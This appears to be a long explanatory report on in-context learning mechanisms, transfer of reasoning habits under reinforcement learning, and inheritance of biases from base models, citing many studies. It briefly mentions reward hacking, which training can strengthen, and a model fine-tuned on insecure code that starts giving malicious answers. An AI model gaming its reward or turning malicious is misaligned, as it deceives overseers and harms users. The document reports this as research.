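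Switching off the strongest induction heads is misleading as a test because it also switches off some heads that help to carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second version. When they removed heads of one type, they skipped any that ranked in the top 2 percent for the other. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over all the tasks, which deletes any information the head would have added about the specific prompt. They removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

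In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy only slightly, about as much as removing heads at random. Removing function vector heads lowered it a great deal, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

Earlier researchers had credited induction heads for understandable reasons. The influential study by Olsson and colleagues (2022) concentrated on very small models, and it measured something else:

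token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

One measure of how well a model learns from its prompt is how much better it predicts text when it has more of the preceding text to use. Copying helps on this measure because names and phrases recur in long documents. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above 345 million weights, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for this measure, although induction heads hardly affected few-shot accuracy. Other studies measured few-shot accuracy but did not separate out the heads that score highly as both types.

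The two kinds of head are also linked during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction helps a model develop the more complex function vector mechanism. This is a guess, since they did not test whether function vectors still emerge when induction heads are prevented from forming, and some function vector heads never had a high induction score. But few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads appeared.

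Removal experiments can also underestimate a mechanism's importance if other parts of the model take over its function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that when researchers remove only the five strongest induction heads, other heads compensate, most of all in the larger GPT-2 models. This is less of a concern for Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, because they removed up to a fifth of all heads. However, in the version where removing induction heads had little effect, they left the strongest function vector heads in place.

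The relative importance of induction heads and function vector heads probably also depends on how developers build the model. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, ran similar removals on models of up to 3 billion weights. The researchers had "grown" some of these models by duplicating blocks of layers during training, while others were "looped", meaning they ran the same layers more than once. Function vector heads were important in all of them, but removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in a standard model.

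### How abstract the code is

If a function vector represented only "give the opposite", it should be much the same however the question is asked. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this on models with up to 72 billion weights, about ten times the size of Yin and Steinhardt's largest. They took vectors for the same seven relations from open-ended questions in English and in another language, and from multiple-choice questions. For a given relation, the vectors from open-ended questions were almost unrelated to those from multiple-choice questions.

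In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt ended with the word "salty". A vector for opposites taken from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector taken from French examples mostly raised the probability of pieces of French words, and the one taken from multiple-choice questions raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points. Other heads held a version of the relation that stayed stable across formats. A vector from those heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever its source, though its effect was generally weaker where the formats matched.

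Todd and colleagues had found their vectors robust to 20 prompt templates, but those templates differed mainly in wording and punctuation. The code a model uses to perform a task seems to mix the task with the expected form of the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that inserting function vectors did not get Gemma 3 models to perform tasks.

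A different experiment gives a better idea of what these heads compute. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B sequences that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. An ABA prompt might read:

lamp tree lamp; cloud spoon cloud; river green …

The answer is "river". The researchers drew the words at random, so the model could not rely on associations between them, and it got 95 percent right. They found three groups of attention heads that act in turn. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark each word by its role, so "lamp" and "cloud" both become A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work like ordinary induction heads, but they continue the pattern of roles and predict that an A comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays A in the current example.

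To check this, the team built pairs of prompts in which the same word had role A in one and role B in the other. Moving the symbolic heads' output from one prompt to the other changed the model's answer as expected if that output represented the word's role. When the team switched off any of the three groups of heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell towards zero.

A head's symbolic induction score correlated at 0.82 with its function vector score but at only 0.13 with its ordinary induction score. At least for this task, then, the heads that carry function vectors appear to perform induction on abstract variables. This would also fit Yin and Steinhardt's finding that many such heads begin as ordinary induction heads. The abstraction is imperfect, because the heads' outputs still contained traces of the particular words. The task's rule is also about as simple as an abstract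 rule can be.

### Selecting a task or learning one

The Peru example does not show that a model can learn anything from a prompt. Its training data paired countries with capitals over and over, so the examples may do no more than select an ability that the model already has. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a prominent theory of this kind, in which the model behaves as though it were applying Bayes' rule:

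p(task | examples) ∝ p(examples | task) × p(task)

p(task) reflects how common the task was in pretraining. After "Luxembourg: Luxembourg", repeating the word and naming the capital are both plausible tasks. After "France: Paris", the first is practically ruled out, and the predictions improve as one task comes to dominate.

In some early experiments, researchers scrambled the labels in the examples, so that a glowing film review might be marked "negative", and models still gave many right answers. The models can't have learned the rule from examples that contradicted it. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, build on a proposal that models use two processes. In task recognition, the model identifies the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and in task learning it works out which answer goes with which text.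 Yang and colleagues found that largely separate heads carry out the two processes in models of up to 34 billion weights. Induction heads were mostly among the recognition heads, as one would expect if copying earlier labels makes all the labels more probable.

A test of learning needs a task whose answer the model cannot have stored. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small invented grammar that changes with every prompt. In one prompt, "small" adds the ending -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows three of the four combinations of size and number, and the model has to supply the fourth.

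| Request | Form |
|---|---|
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

The right answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that only imitates the nearest example, "big one zud", will favour "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, eight clearly favoured the right answer, six clearly favoured the imitation and three were in between. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B imitated the example and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule.

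The ability developed slowly in OLMo-2-7B. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens into pretraining, the word "many" in the request began to influence the answer more than the nearest example did. The model picked the right form from four choices more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could write it unaided after about 3.6 trillion.

A defender of the selection theory can reply that "apply the definitions you have just read" is itself a task learned in pretraining, from dictionaries, contracts and program code. If so, the two sides disagree mainly about what counts as one task. The reply is hard to refute, but a defender who makes it also concedes that a model can use this general task to handle rules that nobody had written down before, which is most of what matters in practice.

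In-context learning seems to be a family of skills that training can strengthen separately. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on a further billion tokens of natural passages that define a term and later use it, but its performance on the invented grammar did not improve. Training on synthetic documents that contained definitions of endings followed by questions about them did improve performance. A different kind of exercise, made from real documents, helped models follow prompts that gave labels new meanings but did not improve their performance on the grammar.

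Experiments with much simpler tasks suggest when a model will select a task it saw in training and when it will learn a new one. Researchers often use linear functions, y = w · x, where each prompt has its own hidden w that the model must infer from pairs of x and y. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that transformers trained on too narrow a range of w could handle only functions from that range. With enough variety, they switched to a solution that worked for every w. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that a model does best on the training data alone by always assuming one of the training tasks. In its experiments on a simpler kind of learning system, the answers for a new task moved towards those for the nearest training task once there were enough training samples.

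Memorisation can displace in-context learning. Kapl and colleagues trained small networks to label handwritten characters after seeing eight labelled examples. When each character kept the same label throughout training, the networks first learned to use the examples, then partly stopped doing so as they memorised the labels. When the labels changed with every sequence, so that memorising them was useless, accuracy reached almost 100 percent. Ordinary text probably resembles the second case often enough to preserve in-context learning, since "she" or "the defendant" refers to different people in different documents.

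*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on realistic material. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on invented or very obscure knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and supplied all of that knowledge in the prompt. The one model tested without this knowledge solved less than 1 percent of the tasks, while ten leading models of the time solved 17 percent on average when given it. Those models are now about a year old, so the 17 percent average is a poor guide to current systems, but the difference between the two results must come from what the models took from the prompt.

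### Uses the developer never tested

It makes little difference to users whether the model picks out a task it learned in training or learns a new one from the examples. Either way, the user chooses the task after the developer has finished training the model. The developers of a spam filter know every label it can return and can measure its error rate before they sell it. But an insurance clerk who pastes ten coded claims into a chatbot creates a new classifier in a minute, using codes that the model's developer has never seen and so could not have tested it on.

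*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* notes that people increasingly give AI agents long tasks that may never have appeared in full in pretraining. Agents can learn from feedback as they work, which goes well beyond learning from a few examples in a prompt. In *EdgeBench* (2026), which gave agents two hours of attempts at 18 tasks, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025).

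Developers can test general skills and block some subjects, but they cannot test every task that a user might define. Good results on standard tests also do not guarantee that a model will assign the clerk's codes correctly. The model may have copied the most similar example instead of following the rule, and on routine claims both give the same answers. The clerk could find out which it did by checking its answers on a few unusual claims by hand.

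## How problem-solving strategies carry over between subjects

In-context learning lets a model infer the task from a prompt, but the model still needs a strategy for doing it. Some strategies are useful in almost any subject. For example, a person who checks each step of a proof can also check each line of a tax return. Language models can learn such habits too, and since about 2024 developers have strengthened these habits largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

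### Learning from a checked answer

Many things can serve as the check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists correct answers, passed software tests, valid proofs and scores from a simulator. One round of training usually goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
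2. A program compares each final answer with the known answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the average.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the better attempts become more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.

Most of the experiments in this section use an algorithm called GRPO, which calculates the advantage A of attempt i from its score rᵢ:

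Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

If one of four attempts is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong attempt gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

The program scores only the final answer, but training adjusts the probability of every token in the attempt. Suppose attempts containing "let me check" reach the right answer more often than others. Over thousands of problems, training will make that phrase and the checking that follows it more probable. The phrase isn't specific to one subject, so the model may start using it in others. Training also strengthens anything else that raises the score, including reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task.

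### Four habits in a number puzzle

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four habits that experts use to solve problems. They tested them on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. In one of their puzzles the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. A solution could use all four habits:

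| Step | Habit |
|---|---|
| 32 is 8 × 4, and 4 is one of the numbers, so the other three have to make 8. | Backward chaining: working back from the goal |
| First get a small number from the two large ones: 30 − 25 = 5. | Subgoal setting: splitting the problem into steps |
| 5 × 3 is 15, which is too big. Drop the multiplication and add: 5 + 3 = 8. | Backtracking: giving up an approach that fails |
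| (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32, and each number appears once. | Verification: checking the result |

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with identical settings. Both scored similarly low at first. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write longer solutions and solve more puzzles, and it scored about 60 percent by the end, compared with 30 percent for Llama. Qwen had shown all four habits more often than Llama even before this training. This fits the training algorithm, which can only strengthen a habit that already appears in some successful attempts.

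To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 example solutions before the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was instructed to use particular habits when writing them. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or beat Qwen after reinforcement learning. When they contained no reasoning, or only placeholder tokens to make up the length, it stayed at 30 to 35 percent, so Llama needed the habits and not just longer solutions.

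The team also tried a set of examples in which every solution was wrong but still contained the habits. Llama did as well after these as after the correct ones, because reinforcement learning supplies its own information about which answers are right. The examples only had to provide useful habits for it to strengthen.

When the examples contained all four habits, training made backtracking and verification more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to differ between tasks, and trying one combination after another works quite well in the game Countdown.

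Until then, the training examples had come from the same game as the test. The team next selected mathematical web pages that contained the habits and used a larger Qwen model to rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning. After training on 8.3 million tokens of this material, Llama reached about Qwen's level on Countdown. Training on similar pages without the habits gave little improvement. The habits had carried over from general mathematics to a number game, though the two are fairly closely related.

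### From mathematics to everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at longer distances. They tested more than 20 open models that developers had trained for mathematics, and found that some had improved in other subjects too while others had become worse. To compare them, they defined a transferability index. For each group of tests, they first calculated the average relative gain:

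ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / score before

The index divides the gain on other tasks by the gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × ΔR(other tasks) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means that other tasks improved half as much as mathematics, in relative terms. A negative index means that the training made performance on other tasks worse.

A model's training method predicted its index better than its size did. To test this, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce a stronger model's worked solutions. With reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and a program scored the answers.

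| Average score, percent | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| Index for other reasoning | | 68.6 | 79.6 |
| Index for tasks that need little reasoning | | −41.2 | 29.3 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement learning model on other reasoning, but the model's four scores average 51.0. The index can also mislead, because a low starting score inflates a relative gain. The model rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent on one planning test, which alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of its relative gain on other reasoning. A version fine-tuned on shorter solutions got an index of 741.5 for other reasoning because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was very small.

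The raw scores are a better guide. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions about format, reinforcement learning raised scores by 7.5 percentage points and fine-tuning lowered them by 24.6. Part of that drop may come from the form of the answers, because the fine-tuned model scored 1.7 percent on a reading comprehension test, which is implausibly low for a model that can solve competition mathematics.

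Reinforcement learning probably does less damage than fine-tuning because the model trains on its own attempts, which consist mostly of tokens it was already likely to produce. Huan and colleagues found that the tokens reinforcement learning shifted were often words such as "But" and "So", which mark a turn in an argument. Fine-tuning moved the model towards another model's wording throughout, including many words unrelated to the task.

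### Which subjects gain from which

Mathematics is only one possible starting point. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic, questions about tables, and "simulation", which here means predicting a program's output without running it. They used a different check for each subject to decide whether an answer earned the reward. For instance, code had to pass every test, while a small second model judged whether science answers meant the same as the reference answer.

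Researchers trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. The models improved noticeably at mathematics, code and science when trained on another subject. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on those subjects directly. Even in mathematics and code, training on other subjects helped much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

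Cheng and colleagues also trained models on a much larger mixture of all six subjects. The 7-billion-weight version scored 39.4 on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Three models of the same size that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1.0 or less. The mixture did not noticeably harm performance in any subject. However, a model trained on only the harder mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on a competition paper than one trained on the full range, but 9.2 points lower on a test of short programming tasks.

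*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The logic problems involved knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on any of the four subjects raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points, but only training on logic made the model good at logic.

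The order of training also mattered. A model that learned mathematics and then science scored 83 percent in mathematics and 41 percent in science. With the order reversed, it scored 78 and 25 percent, so the later mathematics training had erased much of what the model gained from science. When logic was added, the worst reported order averaged 56 percent over the three subjects and the best 69 percent. Mixing all three from the start averaged 72 percent, which makes it the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know the best order in advance.

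Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, wrote programs that generate and check more than 100 types of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks, which require the model to find or follow a procedure, raised its algebra score by 29.1 percentage points and its geometry score by 22.3 (the paper prints both gains with a percent sign). The algebra score more than doubled, and the geometry score rose to 28 times its starting value, which was close to zero.

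The next table gives both measures for some of the results. All the training was reinforcement learning.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics | Code | 29.7 | 40.6 | +10.9 | +37% |
| Yang and colleagues | Logic | Mathematics | 36.4 | 60.6 | +24.2 | +66% |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | Science | 10.7 | 19.6 | +9.0 | +84% |
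| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | Logic | 21.3 | 30.3 | +9.0 | +42% |
| Yang and colleagues | Logic | Logic | 21.1 | 97.7 | +76.6 | +362% |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | Puzzles | 2.1 | 5.9 | +3.8 | +185% |
| Yang and colleagues | Puzzles | Puzzles | 2.3 | 29.0 | +26.7 | +1,157% |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 | +29.1 | +122% |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 | +22.3 | +2,692% |
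| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algebra | Abstract grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 | −2.3 | −36% |

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Before training, the model that Yang and colleagues used got about 10 percent of the four-choice science questions right, while guessing would give 25 percent. It must often have failed to state its answer in a form the grading program could read. In mathematics it started at about 40 percent, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured 71.6 percent for the same base model on the same 500 problems. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a base model that scored 13 percent on these problems, largely because it ignored the answer template. Fine-tuning that taught the template, among other things, raised its score to 55 percent.

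Any training that teaches a model to put its answers in the right format will therefore look like transfer. This distorts Yin and colleagues' estimate less, because only 1.8 percent of the base model's answers in their tests had correct reasoning but the wrong format. Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 8.2 points, and training on open-ended conversation raised it by 7.6. So training on other subjects seems to help with mathematics, but probably by much less than the 18 to 24 points that Yang and colleagues found.

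### Why mathematics gains so easily

Yang et al. and Cheng et al. both suggest that the cause is Qwen's pretraining data, which contained a lot of mathematics and a fair amount of science and code. The model therefore already has most of the knowledge it needs to solve mathematics problems, and training on almost any task that rewards careful reasoning helps it use that knowledge more reliably. It has seen far fewer logic grids, so it has less relevant knowledge for training on another subject to bring out.

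Another explanation is that gains transfer between subjects that call for similar reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., 2026) found that gains can vanish in subjects with different reasoning patterns. Similarity surely matters, but it should help equally in both directions, and logic training added 24 points in mathematics while mathematics training added only 9 in logic. Coverage in pretraining explains this difference better.

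This remains a hypothesis, though, because neither team varied the pretraining data. One result also suggests the opposite. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum scores, and by that measure mathematics was the best subject to train on but the hardest to improve by training on other subjects.

Commercial developers do not appear to rely on transfer alone. Microsoft AI (2026) reports training three separate specialists for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety.

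### Learning to use a tool

A model can also learn when to hand part of a problem to another program. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models to use a Python interpreter, with training problems drawn only from mathematics. On three tests in other subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 44.7 percent without the tool to 53.2 percent with the tool and the training. The 32-billion-parameter model's average rose from 51.8 to 62.0 percent.

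Without the training, giving the models the interpreter lowered these averages to 38.7 and 46.6 percent. The models presumably learned how to turn a question into a calculation and when that is worth doing. This skill is as useful for finding the pressure of a gas at equilibrium in chemistry as it is for solving problems in mathematics.

The comparison doesn't include a model with the same mathematics training but no tool, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning in general. One of the three tests, TheoremQA, also contains a good deal of mathematics. Scores for tool use also depend heavily on the software around the model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work in which small changes to that software reversed the rankings.

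### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers creates abilities or only brings out those a model already has. Much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

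A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises that chance to 50 percent, the model's success rate rises tenfold with one attempt but barely changes with 64. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that base models given hundreds of attempts even outperformed the trained versions, and concluded that training had added no new reasoning.

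Later work mostly supports this for small models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the gains of 20 released models into three parts. Finishing means reaching an answer within the token limit. Reliability means being right more often when the model finishes. Reach counts newly solved problems that the original model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the problems that only the original model could solve. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5 percent of these successes held up on closer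 inspection.

This result is also evidence on transfer. The models had trained almost entirely on mathematics, yet reliability in physics rose in all 16 cases where the original model usually finished in time, by about 3 points on average. But all 20 models had started from versions that could already reason at length, so the study can't show what reinforcement learning does for a model without that skill.

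Two experiments show that a base model may need only small changes to its output to solve more problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 hard competition problems. Wherever the RL-trained model's most likely next token differed from the base model's, they used the trained model's token instead. This happened at about 4 percent of positions and raised the success rate from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3 percent. In the second experiment, they only made the base model start with "Alright", and its success rate reached 13.2 percent.

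*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B's score on easier mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 percent when its answers were made to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75 percent. "Okay" was the first word of 83 percent of the machine-written reasoning examples in a late part of the model's original training data. The team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model on it from an earlier point. The model then scored 37.2 percent when its answers started with "Chicken", up from 2.4 percent before.

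The chicken experiment provides some of the direct evidence that the coverage hypothesis lacked, because changing the earlier training data changed what could trigger reasoning. It also complicates the idea of a latent ability, because Olmo's developers had already trained it on many worked examples of careful reasoning. A "base" model of this kind has therefore learned from much more than ordinary web pages.

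The best evidence for new abilities comes from unfamiliar tasks and longer training. On competition mathematics, Cheng and colleagues reproduced Yue and colleagues' finding with a 7-billion-weight model, whose base version caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. The 32-billion-weight base model never caught up, and on zebra puzzles both trained models solved problems that their base models missed even with many attempts. Cheng and colleagues caution that pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, changes with the randomness of the sampling, so it only roughly measures what a model can do. "What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?" also acknowledges that sustained training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

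For long tasks, the distinction between learning a new skill and using an existing one more reliably matters much less in practice. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 90 percent of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises that figure to 99 percent, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model could already do each step before the training, but it was too unreliable to use for the whole task.

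### Tasks without a checkable answer

A program can check whether a contract contains a termination clause but cannot easily check whether the client should sign. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that open-ended work can have many good answers, and an answer may satisfy one part of a request while failing another. For such work, developers often replace programmed checks with a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences to score whole responses.

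Yin and colleagues compared rewards from a checking program with rewards from a reward model, using 5,000 prompts for each run. Training on mathematics with the checking program raised the score on short programming tasks from 58.5 to 82.9 percent, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation with the reward model did. AI judges preferred the mathematics-trained model's replies to those of a reference model 29.9 percent of the time, up from 4.3 percent before training. The conversation-trained model reached 61.2 percent.

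The conversation model almost matched the mathematics model in mathematics and programming, even though it was trained without reference answers. Gains therefore carried over well from open-ended tasks to checkable ones, but only partly in the other direction. Replacing the checking program with the reward model made little difference when the prompts were still mathematics problems, so the model also needed training on open-ended prompts.

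Leading commercial models seem to have the same weakness on a larger scale. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, updated its measurements of the length of tasks the best models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, progress was still exponential on some tasks, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

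Timothy B. Lee sees a similar pattern in the labour market. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), he argues that AI is transforming programming and mathematics but is not close to doing the same for lawyers, architects or salespeople. He compares the problem to training a robot in simulation. The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk this way, and it walked in the real world without further changes, but the method works less well for many other tasks. Adoption also depends on liability, regulation and clients' trust, so slow change in legal work or architecture is weaker evidence about transfer than METR's tests.

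## How flaws and bad habits carry over to new tasks

Flaws can carry over to new tasks just as skills can. A product can inherit a flaw from its base model, such as a tendency to assume that surgeons are men. Training a model for one narrow job can also introduce a flaw that spreads to unrelated behaviour. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to personal questions.

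### Inheriting a flaw from the base model

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the Stanford report's idea that adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model derived from BERT, for two jobs, recognising a person's occupation from an online biography and flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each occupation they compared biographies of people who use different pronouns:

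bias = TPR(she/her) / TPR(he/him)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of an occupation's biographies that the classifier labels correctly. The TPR ratio divides the rate for biographies that use "she" by the rate for those that use "he", so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Surgeons' biographies were 1.3 times as likely to be labeled correctly if they used "he", which gives a ratio of about 0.77.

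The team then weakened the base model's gender associations, added random noise to it, or replaced it with an untrained network before fine-tuning. The finished classifier's biases hardly changed. Even without pretraining, its biases across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the normal version. The fine-tuning data explained far more. A 10 percent higher share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5 percent higher ratio, while a typical reduction in the base model's bias went with a change of only 0.5 percent.

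But the base model mattered when the team tried to clean the fine-tuning data by removing every mention of groups such as gay or Jewish people from the Wikipedia comments. The pretrained classifier kept almost the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern), while the classifier without pretraining lost it (0.09). The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because the word appeared so often as an insult in the web text used to pretrain RoBERTa. So a company may not notice the base model's bias when its fine-tuning data is also biased, and the bias may remain after it cleans that data.

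In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) concluded more firmly that models inherit their flaws. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an answer towards it. For example, a model might allocate more of a budget to some purpose if the question first mentions 74 percent.

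They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. If the biases came from the instructions, models with the same instruction data should have similar biases. If they came from pretraining, models with the same base should. The team described each model by its list of 32 bias scores and measured how well the models fell into groups:

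s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the other group. The average of s can range from −1 to 1. It was 0.104 when the team grouped models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Pretraining mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlapped considerably. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could account for some of the difference. This is less of a concern because Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more alike, showed the same pattern.

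Differences in later training can reconcile the two studies. Steed and colleagues used a large set of labelled examples for one job, which taught the classifier directly how to treat "she" and "he". General instruction data contains little about anchoring, so it leaves the base model's habits mostly unchanged. Flaws should therefore carry over strongly unless later training is both extensive and directly relevant to them.

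### When inheritance is strong and when it is weak

Most of the newer work fits this rule. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed social stereotypes through more than 780 saved versions of models with up to 13 billion weights. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. In a model with 1 billion weights, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7 percent of pretraining, while the model was learning which words tend to occur together. Post-training changed this preference only slightly. When the researchers copied internal states from a base model into its post-trained version, those states supported the stereotype about as well as the post-trained model's own states did.

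Yahia and colleagues found no simple way to reduce bias by improving the pretraining data. Leaving out text from Reddit reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but it raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. Their tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences, and a chatbot can assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence yet still avoid the stereotype in its answers.

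Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it should carry over more of the model's flaws than other ways of adapting it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun meant. Across 40 occupations, the gender bias in a model's answers to a prompt correlated at 0.94 or more with the bias in its plain next-token predictions. On a different test, the correlation for age was at least 0.98, which matters for uses such as hiring. For nationality, it was as low as 0.42. A high correlation means that the bias follows a similar pattern across occupations, but its size can differ. In Llama 3 70B, a prompt without examples cut the average bias from 22 to 10 percentage points.

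In image models, bias before adaptation may not reliably predict bias afterwards. *From Global to Local* (2025) found this across many versions of CLIP, a type of model that connects pictures with text. The paper's proposed explanation is that different CLIP models end up with the same internal representation when developers adapt them to the same language model.

Reward models also inherit biases from the models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models by having them score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words for achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words for relationships, such as "love". The base models already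 differed in the same way before they were turned into reward models.

The team then trained its own reward models from both base models on the same human preferences. About 100,000 comparisons closed most of the gap. But two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that group's method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

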